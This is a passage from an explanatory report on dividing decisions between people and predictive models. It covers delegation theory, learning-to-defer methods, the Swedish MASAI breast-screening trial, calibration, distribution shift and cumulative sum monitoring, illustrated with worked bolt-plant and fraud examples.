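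The law comes from the arithmetic of tables and, as Ashby wrote, "owes nothing to experiment". It counts outcomes without weighing them, so a plant cannot use it to tell a $30 loss from a $1,000 one. Its main condition, that no outcome repeats within a column, also fails in the worked example, because scrapping costs $100 whatever the cause. Ashby allowed for repeats by lowering the minimum to r ÷ (k × c) when each outcome can appear k times in a column. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, uses the word "buffering" for variety that disappears without any response. For example, nuts with a slightly looser fit would buffer the plant against thick bolts.

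### When the person has aims of her own

Unlike Ashby's regulator, a person with the power to override may have interests that conflict with her task, and a longer list of options then gives her more room to pursue them. The economist Bengt Holmström posed this as the *delegation problem* in 1977. A principal, who has the right to decide, leaves the decision to a better-informed agent but fixes in advance which actions the agent may choose. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) summarises the trade-off, the principal has to give the agent discretion to use his information, but the agent can also use that discretion to bias the decision in his own favour.

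Suppose the ideal length of a press stop after an alarm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The plant manager can't tell the ideal length. The engineer can, but she likes to be thorough and always prefers a stop 12 minutes longer than the ideal. The manager measures the loss by the square of the error. If he lets her choose freely, the average loss is 12² = 144. If he orders a 30-minute stop every time, the average loss is 300.

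A cap does better than either. The best cap is 60 − 12 = 48 minutes, which reduces the average loss to about 106. It limits the engineer whenever the ideal stop is longer than 36 minutes, and in those cases the ideal stop averages 48 minutes. The cap should be lower the more her preference differs from the manager's. If she always wanted 30 extra minutes, the best cap would be 30, which is what the manager would order without her.

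Later economists differ slightly on how much of this Holmström proved. Alonso and Matouschek say he showed that a best unbroken range of actions exists but did not work out what it looks like. Ball and Gao say he proved that such a range is the best kind of set under the assumptions of the press-stop example. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions under which a range is best, which hold when the two parties' aims are close enough.

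The result requires that the engineer knows the ideal length, that the manager knows her bias, and that he cannot pay her according to results. He also has to keep his word. Alonso and Matouschek point out in the 2004 paper that employees who expect their superiors to overrule them may act strategically, and the firm may then waste what they know.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or hands the case to an agent, who has private information and possibly different aims. There are two states of the world and two actions. Xu proves that handing over the case strictly helps the principal if and only if the agent's private information could lead to either action and the principal would always make the same choice as the agent given the same information.

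The bolt plant without rework fits this model. The manager wants to scrap a lot when the chance of drift is above 10 per cent, because 0.1 × $1,000 equals the $100 cost of scrapping. If the engineer loses a bonus on every scrapped lot, so that scrapping feels to her like a $300 loss, she scraps only when the chance is above 30 per cent. The two disagree when the chance is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the outcome then depends on how accurate her inspection is.

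| Accuracy of her inspection | Chance of drift when she finds a faulty gauge | Her decision on that finding | Manager's preference | Expected cost if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | Scrap | Scrap | $100 |
| 80% | 27% | Accept | Scrap | $176 |
| 90% | 14% | Accept | Scrap | $118 |
| 95% | 7% | Accept | Accept | $89 |

At 60 per cent accuracy she scraps everything, as the machine would. At 80 per cent the plant does much worse, even though she knows more, because her evidence is enough to satisfy her but not the manager. Handing her the decision saves money only above about 93 per cent. Xu proves in general that a better-informed agent can make the results worse if the principal must always hand over the decision, but never if the principal is free to keep it.

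Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can make decisions worse, and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Xu reads the Act as requiring a person to make every decision, but the wording Xu quotes requires only that people can effectively oversee the system. The manager could meet that standard without giving the engineer the final word on every lot. Xu also shows that the most accurate prediction is not always the best one to give a biased agent, since a moderately confident prediction can push her towards the wrong action.

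The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's aims and accuracy, and that the agent combines evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Xu doubts that real people often meet these conditions. The model also gives both parties the same two actions, so it covers the value of information but not the value of options. If the engineer here is allowed to order rework and keeps her bonus on reworked lots, she and the manager both prefer rework unless the chance of drift is below about 1 per cent. Their disagreement disappears, and the cost falls to $22, not counting her time.

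### Giving the person a reason to find out

Xu's agent has his information from the start, but the engineer has to walk to the press and look. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask who should have the final say when the person learns only by making an effort. They adapt a model from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, in which increasing an agent's real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

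In a numerical version of the bolt plant example, the plant's best remedy is worth $100 to it, and the engineer's favourite is worth $90. The engineer gets a satisfaction of 1 from her favourite and 0.5 from the plant's best remedy. The machine finds the plant's best remedy with probability E. The engineer finds her favourite with probability e, and her effort to find it reduces her satisfaction by e² ÷ 2. If neither finds a remedy, nobody acts and the plant gains nothing.

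If the machine has the final say, her work matters only when the machine finds nothing, so she chooses e = 1 − E. If she has the final say, her work always counts, but the machine's suggestion is a tolerable substitute, and she chooses e = 1 − E ÷ 2. The plant's expected gains are then:

| Machine finds the best remedy | Her chance of finding one if the machine decides | Her chance if she decides | Plant's gain if the machine decides | Plant's gain if she decides |
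|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | $90 | $90 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | $72.50 | $80 |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | $83.60 | $86 |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | $90.90 | $90 |

This plant does worse with a machine that finds the best remedy 80 per cent of the time than with no machine, because the engineer stops looking for remedies herself. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving her the final say recovers part of the loss. A machine that finds the best remedy 90 per cent of the time is good enough to decide by itself.

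They conclude that an owner may prefer a machine that is less reliable than it could be. An owner may even want one with a bias that the person dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid its suggestions. They call this "antagonistic AI". This conclusion depends on the owner having no better way to make her look. A plant that can check whether the engineer measured the lot, and pay her for it, doesn't need a bad machine. The model also assumes that everyone knows how reliable the machine is and that it serves the owner's aims perfectly. Person and machine choose among the same remedies, so the model, like Xu's, does not cover actions that only she can take.

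Limiting the permitted actions can also give the agent a reason to investigate. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to spend effort to learn the state. When his bias is small, the best permitted set excludes choices above a cap and choices close to the one he would make if he knew nothing. In the press-stop example, that uninformed choice is 42 minutes, the average ideal of 30 plus the engineer's usual 12. If the manager rules out stops of about 42 minutes, an engineer who has not looked at the press has to pick a stop that she thinks is too short or too long, so she has more reason to look. However, she also cannot choose 42 minutes when it is the right answer.

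### Caps, floors and shortened lists

In some systems, the machine makes the choice and people only set bounds on it. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give the example of a petrol station. Pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager, who knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, sets a cap of $5.00. The station then charges the lower of the software's price and the cap.

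A cap above the ideal price can't do harm, because it only lowers prices that were too high. A cap below the ideal also lowers good prices, and the manager doesn't know the ideal price. Chen and colleagues show that a human cap usually adds nothing when the software uses a sound method and has plenty of data. Suppose the software estimates a quantity by averaging 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10 cents. Their condition guarantees a benefit if the caps that fall below the true value miss it by no more than about 0.7 cents (root mean square). With 10,000 readings, the limit falls to 0.07 cents.

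Research has found three situations in which bounds help even with unlimited data: the software ignores competitors, assumes the wrong kind of demand curve, or learns from corrupted data. To illustrate the first, suppose a station sells 12 − 2p + q thousand gallons when it charges p dollars and its rival charges q. If the two prices have always moved together, software that ignores the rival estimates sales as 12 − p thousand gallons and recommends $6. If the rival now charges $4, the station sells 4,000 gallons at $6 and takes in $24,000. If its manager matches the rival's price, it sells 8,000 gallons and takes in $32,000.

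The station manager improves the result because the software could already set the right price. A bound cannot add an action that the machine lacks. If the bolt plant's engineer is only allowed to forbid the machine from accepting suspect lots, the machine scraps them all and the cost stays at $100.

A system can also limit which actions a person can choose. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as strong wind or a failing battery. The screen always displayed six actions, but people could select only one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. They had seven seconds to choose. The nine emergencies that counted towards accuracy each had exactly one action that would save the drone, and people could always select it.

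People with a single selectable action naturally did best and were fastest, but they felt less autonomous than every other group, and the difference grew over the rounds. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six choices did. In direct comparisons, accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six choices. Within those groups, people who felt more autonomous chose better, although this is a correlation and success may have caused the feeling.

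Faas and colleagues never hid the right action in the scored rounds, so their accuracy figures show the best case for shortened lists. Suppose people pick correctly 60 per cent of the time from six actions, and 75 per cent of the time from two if the right one is there. The shorter list then improves accuracy only if it contains the right action more than 80 per cent of the time. A list drawn up for the old operating conditions can fall below that level when conditions change, and a person who sees what is needed will be unable to select it because it is greyed out.

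## How does a predictive model decide which cases to hand to a person?

Calling the engineer is worthwhile only for some lots, so the plant would benefit from knowing in advance which ones. Many predictive models help by giving a probability with each prediction. Suppose the bolt plant photographs a few bolts from every lot, and a model trained on old photographs predicts whether the lot has surface cracks. The model's *confidence* is its estimate of the probability that its prediction is right.

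### Chow's rule

Under *Chow's rule*, a model hands a case to a person when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the loss from review. C. K. Chow developed the rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970, the first of which was about reading printed characters.

Let a wrong verdict cost the plant $100 and a review $10, and let the reviewer err 5 per cent of the time. If the model's confidence is q, acting on its verdict costs 100 × (1 − q) on average. A review costs 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15, counting the reviewer's own mistakes. The plant should therefore escalate when

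100 × (1 − q) > 15, or q < 0.85.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, a human review costs $10, and the reviewer errs 5 per cent of the time. Sending a case to review then has an expected cost of $15, including the reviewer's errors. Acting on a prediction with 70 per cent confidence has an expected cost of $30, so a review saves $15. At 95 per cent confidence the expected cost is $5, so a review wastes $10. The model therefore hands over cases when its confidence is below 85 per cent. This threshold would rise to 90 per cent if the reviewer never erred, and fall to 70 per cent if the reviewer erred 20 per cent of the time.

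Textbooks express the cost of handing a case to a person as a fraction, c, of the cost of an error. Here c is 0.15. The rule escalates a case when its most likely verdict has a probability of 1 − c or less. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c varies from case to case. If a lot is already in a warehouse across town and reviewing it costs $30, the threshold for that lot falls to 65 per cent. With two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50 per cent. If a plant's reviews cost more than $45, the threshold is below 50 per cent, so the plant should let the model decide every case.

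A single confidence threshold works only if all errors cost the same. Suppose a card company loses $500 when it approves a fraudulent purchase and $20 when it refuses a genuine one, and a $5 phone call can settle which it is. If the probability of fraud is p, approving costs 500p dollars on average and refusing costs 20 × (1 − p). The call is the cheapest option when p is between 1 and 75 per cent. The company should therefore call about a purchase that is 98 per cent likely to be genuine, but refuse one that is 80 per cent likely to be fraudulent without calling.

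### Comparing the model with the person

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has the same error rate on every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and they may do badly on the same cases as the model. Suppose the plant's 50 daily lots fall into three kinds, and the engineer judges them from the same photographs the model uses.

| Kind of lot | Lots per day | Model right | Engineer right | Net gain from one review |
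|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 10 | 60% | 60% | −$10 |
| New coating on the bolts | 10 | 80% | 98% | +$8 |
| Ordinary | 30 | 98% | 97% | −$11 |

If the engineer has time for ten reviews and the plant gives her the cases the model is least certain about, she gets the blurred photographs, which she can't make out either. The plant spends $100 on reviews and still wrongly ships or scraps an average of 6.6 lots per day, the same as without her. If it gives her the coated bolts instead, the errors fall to 4.8 per day.

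Low confidence marks the cases that are hard for the model, and some of those are hard for everyone. The ranking would change if the engineer could examine the bolts through a magnifying glass. If this let her judge 95 per cent of the blurred lots correctly, reviewing one would gain $25, because she would have information that the model can't get from the blurred photographs.

*Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that builds this comparison into the model. Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). Let x be the information the model has about a case, Y the right verdict and M the verdict the person would give. If reviews are free and all errors cost the same, the best policy is to hand over the case when

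P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x).

The left side is the probability that this person gets this case right. The right side is the probability of the most likely verdict, which is the model's best chance of being right. If a review costs a fraction c(x) of the cost of an error, the plant subtracts c(x) from the left side. If the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time and c(x) is 0.10, the threshold is again 0.85, so the earlier calculation is the special case in which the person is equally accurate on every case.

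### Training a model to defer

To apply the rule, a designer needs past cases with the information, the right verdict and the person's verdict recorded for each. An obvious method is to train one model to predict the right verdict and another to predict when the person will be right, and then compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how this can fail. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the person judges the larger group perfectly. The model can only separate verdicts with a straight line. If it is trained on its own, it compromises between the groups with a line that probably suits neither. Training that takes account of the person can leave the larger group to her and fit the line to the smaller one.

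Their own method treats "defer" as one more verdict. For K possible verdicts, the network produces K + 1 scores and converts them into shares s that add up to one. On each past case, training reduces the loss

−log s(right verdict) − [M = Y] × log s(defer),

where the bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. The first term raises the score of the right verdict. The second raises the score for deferring, but only on cases the person got right. In use, the system hands over a case when "defer" scores at least as high as every verdict.

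Suppose that for lots like this one the probability of cracks is 0.7, the probability of no cracks is 0.3, and the engineer is right with probability 0.9. The loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to these three numbers, which add up to 1.9. The shares are therefore 0.37 for "cracks", 0.16 for "no cracks" and 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, and the optimal rule also defers because 0.9 exceeds 0.7. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the two always agree in this way, which makes their loss "consistent", meaning that the best possible solution to the training problem is also the best policy for the model and the person together.

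That guarantee applies to models flexible enough to represent any pattern. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that, for a restricted class of models, minimising the loss may not find a model that makes no errors together with the person, even if the class contains one. The scores can also be hard to interpret as probabilities. In the example, the engineer's chance of being right is 0.47 ÷ (1 − 0.47), or about 0.9. But the loss does not keep the "defer" share below one half, and a share of 0.6 would imply that she is right 150 per cent of the time. Later researchers proposed other losses to deal with both problems.

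### Budgets and several reviewers

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to each review, and the number of reviews depends on that penalty. Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they need to limit the number of reviews instead. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related approach, selective classification, in which the designer limits the share of cases the model may decline.

When reviewers can check only a fixed number of lots, the plant should rank lots by how much a review of each would gain and work down the list. The engineer with the magnifying glass gains $25 by reviewing a blurred lot and $8 by reviewing a coated one. If she can review eight lots a day, all eight should be blurred. If she can review twelve, she should take the ten blurred lots and two coated ones. More of her time is therefore worth $25 per extra review up to the tenth lot, $8 from the eleventh to the twentieth,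 and nothing after that.

The plant can rank lots this way only if it can look at the whole day's lots at once. When they arrive one at a time, it has to choose a threshold that would have used up the budget on an average past day, and some lots will have to wait on a day with many hard ones.

When several reviewers are available, the model must also choose which one gets the case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, give each expert a cost made up of a charge for errors and a fixed fee, and treat the model as one more expert. The best choice is the expert with the lowest expected cost on the case. Suppose a technician costs $2 per lot, the engineer costs $10, and an error costs $100. On scratches, the technician is right 95 per cent of the time and the engineer 97 per cent, so their expected costs are $7 and $13. On hairline cracks, the technician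 is right 70 per cent of the time and the engineer 96 per cent, so their expected costs are $32 and $14. Scratches should go to the technician and cracks to the engineer, unless the model's own expected cost is lower than both.

The drawback is that training data is expensive, since standard methods need every expert's verdict on every past case. DeSalvo and colleagues developed a procedure that asks at most one expert per case and focuses on cases where the answer would most help determine the routing. In their experiments, it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries. The procedure limits the number of questions asked during training, but not how many cases reach people afterwards.

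### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

The learned comparison between model and reviewer also goes out of date within a single shift if the reviewer tires. If an engineer is right 95 per cent of the time in the morning and 88 per cent in the late afternoon, the engineer should get any lot on which the model's confidence is below 85 per cent at first, but only those below 78 per cent later.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. False alarms per thousand healthy women therefore rose from about 173 to about 283.

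Mou and colleagues allow for a person's accuracy changing over time, so the system defers to her when her current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. They built one version with a separate "defer" score for each position in a sequence of cases. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case and takes in whether the person's latest checked answer was right. They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

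Mou and colleagues simulated the people. For everyday images, the simulated person's accuracy followed the curve of one of three real annotators over 50 steps. For chest X-rays, it followed a published study of how radiology residents tire over a working week, with the changes amplified to make differences between the methods visible. For abusive tweets, they made up three accuracy curves of ten steps each.

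| Task and simulated person | Time ignored | Separate score for each step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Images, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Images, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general residents | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency residents | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
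| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The percentages are the accuracy of the person and the model together. The X-ray figures are the probability that a randomly chosen image with a given finding scores higher than one without it, averaged over 14 findings.

The gains come mostly from learning how a person's accuracy changes over time. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the annotators' answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 percentage points, because the time step already provided most of the useful information. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from her usual pattern, but it added only 0.58 points even when her accuracy temporarily fell by 15 points. A plant that knows its engineer becomes less accurate after three o'clock could get much of the benefit by using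 the time of day to decide when to hand over cases.

Mou and colleagues also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers in their original order. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated results, although the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers say the method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use.

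The system can check the person's answers only on cases it hands her. If it estimates that her accuracy is low and stops sending her cases, it cannot detect a later recovery, such as after a lunch break. Mou and colleagues suggest handing her an occasional case to find out. They also warn that the model takes over more decisions when it rates the person poorly, which reduces oversight if that rating is wrong, and they want her to still be able to override it.

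### A randomised trial in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, which takes a great deal of labour, nearly all of it spent on healthy women. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could decide which examinations need a second reader. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial randomly assigned women at four sites to the model-supported procedure or to ordinary double reading. In the model-supported group, commercial software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

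Every scan still had a human reader, and the model's score determined only how much human attention it got. Because the scale is set by tenths, the programme knows roughly how many second readings to expect. The readers could see the score and, on scans scored 8 or above, marks on suspicious areas. For the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, they were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

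The trial escalated scans by risk of cancer, not by the model's uncertainty. Earlier studies of the same software had found 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers among scans scored 10. If that held in the trial, screening found cancer in about 6 in 100 women in the top group and about 1 in 1,000 of the rest. On those figures, "no cancer" was the more likely verdict even in the top group, with about 94 per cent confidence. A second reading is still worthwhile there because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary reading. The card company telephones about purchases that are probably genuine for the same reason.

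*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection results for the full group of women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

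| Outcome | Second reader for high scores | Always two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Readings fell by 44 per cent. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This result met the standard but did not establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

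Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from extra detections, and little of it from fewer cancers turning up later. Screening found 76 more cancers in the first group, while the published figures imply about 82 interval cancers in that group and 93 in the second, a difference of 11. Some of the extra cancers may have otherwise surfaced in a later round, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Lång told HealthDay, in *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows*, that studies of these women's future screening rounds would help to establish the long-term benefits and risks.

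The trial also cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the scores and marks on the screen, because the women in the first group received all three. The marks may have helped the single reader find cancers she would otherwise have missed. She was experienced as well, because the trial let only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging read alone.

In a bolder procedure, the model reads every scan first and a radiologist reads only those it rates as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that applied this procedure to 30,724 past examinations. It could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Because the study used past examinations, it does not show how radiologists would read if nearly every scan they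 got came with a warning.

### Calibrated scores and familiar cases

All these rules need *calibrated* probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, 85 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 85 per cent confidence are right. Suppose the plant's model reports 90 per cent confidence on lots where it is right only 75 per cent of the time. The plant acts on those verdicts at an expected cost of $25 each, although a review would have cost $15. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

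The probabilities don't all need to be exact, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88 or 96 per cent. A plant should therefore check calibration most carefully near its escalation threshold.

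It can also check whether a higher threshold leaves the model with safer cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if the model is no more accurate in any band of scores than on the cases above that band. Suppose the model is right on 97 per cent of lots scored between 90 and 95, but on only 93 per cent of those scored higher, because one kind of coating hides cracks in photographs. Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 would then send the engineer the lots the model judges more accurately and leave the model with those it gets wrong more often.

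These checks require the right answers, which can take a long time to arrive. The plant may learn of a cracked bolt from a customer's complaint a month later, and the Swedish trial needed two years of follow-up to count its interval cancers. Learning to defer also requires a record of the reviewer's decisions, so a new engineer starts with a routing rule fitted to her predecessor's strengths. Every estimate of the model's accuracy or the engineer's comes from cases like those in the record. If a supplier introduces a coating absent from the old photographs, the model may pass cracked bolts with high confidence, and the lots will ship without her review.

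## How can a system tell that its operating conditions have changed?

The bolt plant's model scores each lot by how closely it resembles old photographs, but the score doesn't measure whether those photographs still apply. To find out, someone has to compare many recent cases with many old ones.

### Three kinds of change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it now receives. Let x be the model's input for a case and y the right answer.

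In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. A supermarket camera that recognises fruit scans more mangoes in summer, but mangoes look the same as they did in winter. The camera's accuracy falls only if it is worse at recognising mangoes than the fruit they replace.

In *label shift*, an outcome becomes more or less common, so P(y) changes, but cases with that outcome still look the same. For example, flu causes fever and a cough in both January and July, but a person with both symptoms is much less likely to have flu in July.

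*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x). For example, a commuter who leaves home at 8:00 gets to work at 8:30 until the bridge on her route closes. After that, she arrives later even though she still leaves at 8:00.

Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too, as the flu example shows. It is easier to correct than other changes in P(y | x) because P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed.

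### Why confidence in single cases misses the change

Suppose a card company's fraud model relies on one signal, a purchase from an unfamiliar phone abroad. The signal appears in 81 per cent of frauds and 1 per cent of genuine purchases, so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 81. If 10 per cent of the purchases that reach the model are frauds, the odds before the signal are 1 to 9. After the signal they are

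81 × 1/9 = 9,

or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent. If fraud then falls to 1 per cent of purchases, the odds after the signal are

81 × 1/99 = 0.82,

which is a probability of 45 per cent.

The model learned its probabilities when fraud was at 10 per cent, so it still refuses purchases with the signal at 90 per cent confidence and approves the others at 98 per cent. If the company escalates only cases with confidence below 85 per cent, the model escalates nothing, even though more than half of the customers it refuses are now honest.

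The number of refusals shows that something has changed, but not why. Fraud may have become rarer, or fraudsters may have learned to avoid unfamiliar phones. In the last column of this table, fraud stays at 10 per cent but the signal appears in only 9 per cent of frauds.

| Per 10,000 purchases | Before | Fraud becomes rarer | Fraudsters avoid the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
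| Frauds refused | 810 | 81 | 90 |
| Genuine purchases refused | 90 | 99 | 90 |
| Share of purchases refused | 9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Share of refusals that are frauds | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 97.2% | 98.8% | 90.0% |

If the company knows that fraud has only become rarer, it can correct the model without waiting for any outcomes. The share of refusals f and the share of frauds π are related by

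f = 0.81 × π + 0.01 × (1 − π), so π = (f − 0.01) ÷ 0.80.

A refusal share of 1.8 per cent gives π = 1 per cent. The odds of fraud before the signal have fallen from 1/9 to 1/99, so the company should divide the model's odds by 11. Odds of 9 to 1 (90 per cent) then become 0.82 to 1 (45 per cent). But if the fraudsters have changed their methods, the calculation still gives π = 1 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent.

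### Monitoring inputs, scores and errors

Tests on inputs compare recent cases with a reference set. The bolt plant could compare the brightness of this week's photographs with last year's, and would probably notice a shiny new coating on the first day. It would also get an alarm if someone replaced the lamp above the camera, even if the bolts were the same. These tests miss concept drift that does not change the inputs. For example, after the bridge closes, the commuter's departure time is still eight, but leaving then may no longer get them to work on time.

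Tests on scores track the model's outputs, such as its average confidence or the share of cases it refuses or escalates. They monitor one score instead of dozens of inputs, and they don't raise an alarm when an input that the model ignores changes. But the two changes in the table produce the same scores, so these tests can't distinguish them.

Scores can therefore be a poor guide to lost accuracy. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so some monitors use average confidence to estimate accuracy. The fraud model's average confidence rises from 97.2 to 97.8 per cent whether fraud becomes rarer or fraudsters avoid the signal. As an estimate of accuracy, 97.8 per cent is one percentage point too low in the first case and nearly eight points too high in the second.

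Errors are the most direct evidence that conditions have changed, but the system's owner has to choose which ones to count. When fraud becomes rarer, a fraud model's overall accuracy rises, but a much smaller share of its refusals turn out to be frauds. A company that monitors only overall accuracy would see an improvement, so it should monitor that share too.

### The cumulative sum chart

A stream of inputs, scores or errors needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to call someone. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published an alternative to the Shewhart chart, the *cumulative sum chart*, which adds up small deviations until they become convincing. With common settings, it works as follows:

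1. Express each reading as z, its distance from the target in standard deviations.
2. Start two totals, U for upward changes and D for downward ones, at zero.
3. After each reading, replace U with U + z − 0.5 and D with D − z − 0.5. If either total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Call a person when either total exceeds 5.

If the readings are 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.8, the upward total goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8 and 5.1, and the chart triggers a call to someone at the seventh reading. All seven readings are well below the Shewhart limit of 3. The total was last at zero after the first reading, which suggests that the change began with the second, so the engineer can start checking lots from there.

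The 0.5 comes from comparing how probable a reading is with and without a change. For normally distributed readings, a value z is e^(z − 0.5) times as probable if the mean has risen by one standard deviation as it is if nothing has changed. The running total of z − 0.5 therefore measures the evidence for a rise. When the total reaches 5, the readings since it was last zero are e^5, or about 150, times as probable with a rise as with no change. Resetting the total to zero stops a long quiet period from cancelling the evidence of a later change.

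| Change in the mean, in standard deviations | Average readings to a call: Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum chart detects a change of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the basic Shewhart chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. Running all eight Shewhart tests at the bolt plant was about as fast as the cumulative sum chart, but it gave a false alarm every 88 samples. The basic Shewhart chart detects a change of three standard deviations slightly faster, so some plants run both charts.

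The same method can detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose a model normally gets 5 per cent of lots wrong, and the plant wants to know if the rate doubles. Each error adds the logarithm of 0.10 ÷ 0.05, which is 0.69, to the total, and each correct verdict subtracts 0.05. Once the rate has doubled, the total rises by only about 0.02 per lot on average, so detecting the change takes roughly 200 checked lots. That is four days if staff check all 50 lots a day, and eight weeks if they check five a day.

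### Late outcomes, missing outcomes and too much data

Checking takes time, and some outcomes arrive late no matter what staff do. If cardholders take a month to report fraud, even a chart that needs only one day's outcomes will not alert staff until a month after the change. The model keeps deciding cases in the meantime, and the number at risk is the daily volume multiplied by the delay. A business that grows quickly therefore makes more decisions before it learns whether the first ones were sound.

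Other outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the card company doesn't learn whether a refused purchase was genuine unless the customer complains. When fraud becomes rarer, most of the new harm falls on refused customers, whose outcomes the company can't count.

The company can fill this gap by escalating a few confident cases at random. Suppose it telephones 20 customers whose purchases the model would refuse, each with a 90 per cent estimated chance of fraud. The caller should find about 18 frauds. If the caller finds only nine, something has changed. At $5 a call, the check costs $100. Escalating only the cases where the model is uncertain would have missed these customers, because the model was confident about all 20.

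When a business has a great deal of data, nearly every comparison finds a statistically significant difference. Suppose a business records a million purchases a month, and the share made on phones rises from 30.0 per cent last month to 30.2 per cent this month. The rise exceeds three standard errors, although it probably has no practical effect. With a thousand purchases a month, the share would have to move by about six points to exceed three standard errors.

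A better alarm requires a minimum effect as well as statistical significance. The company could estimate how many decisions would change if the model were corrected, or how much money the shift would cost, and call someone only when the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

### Zillow Offers in 2021

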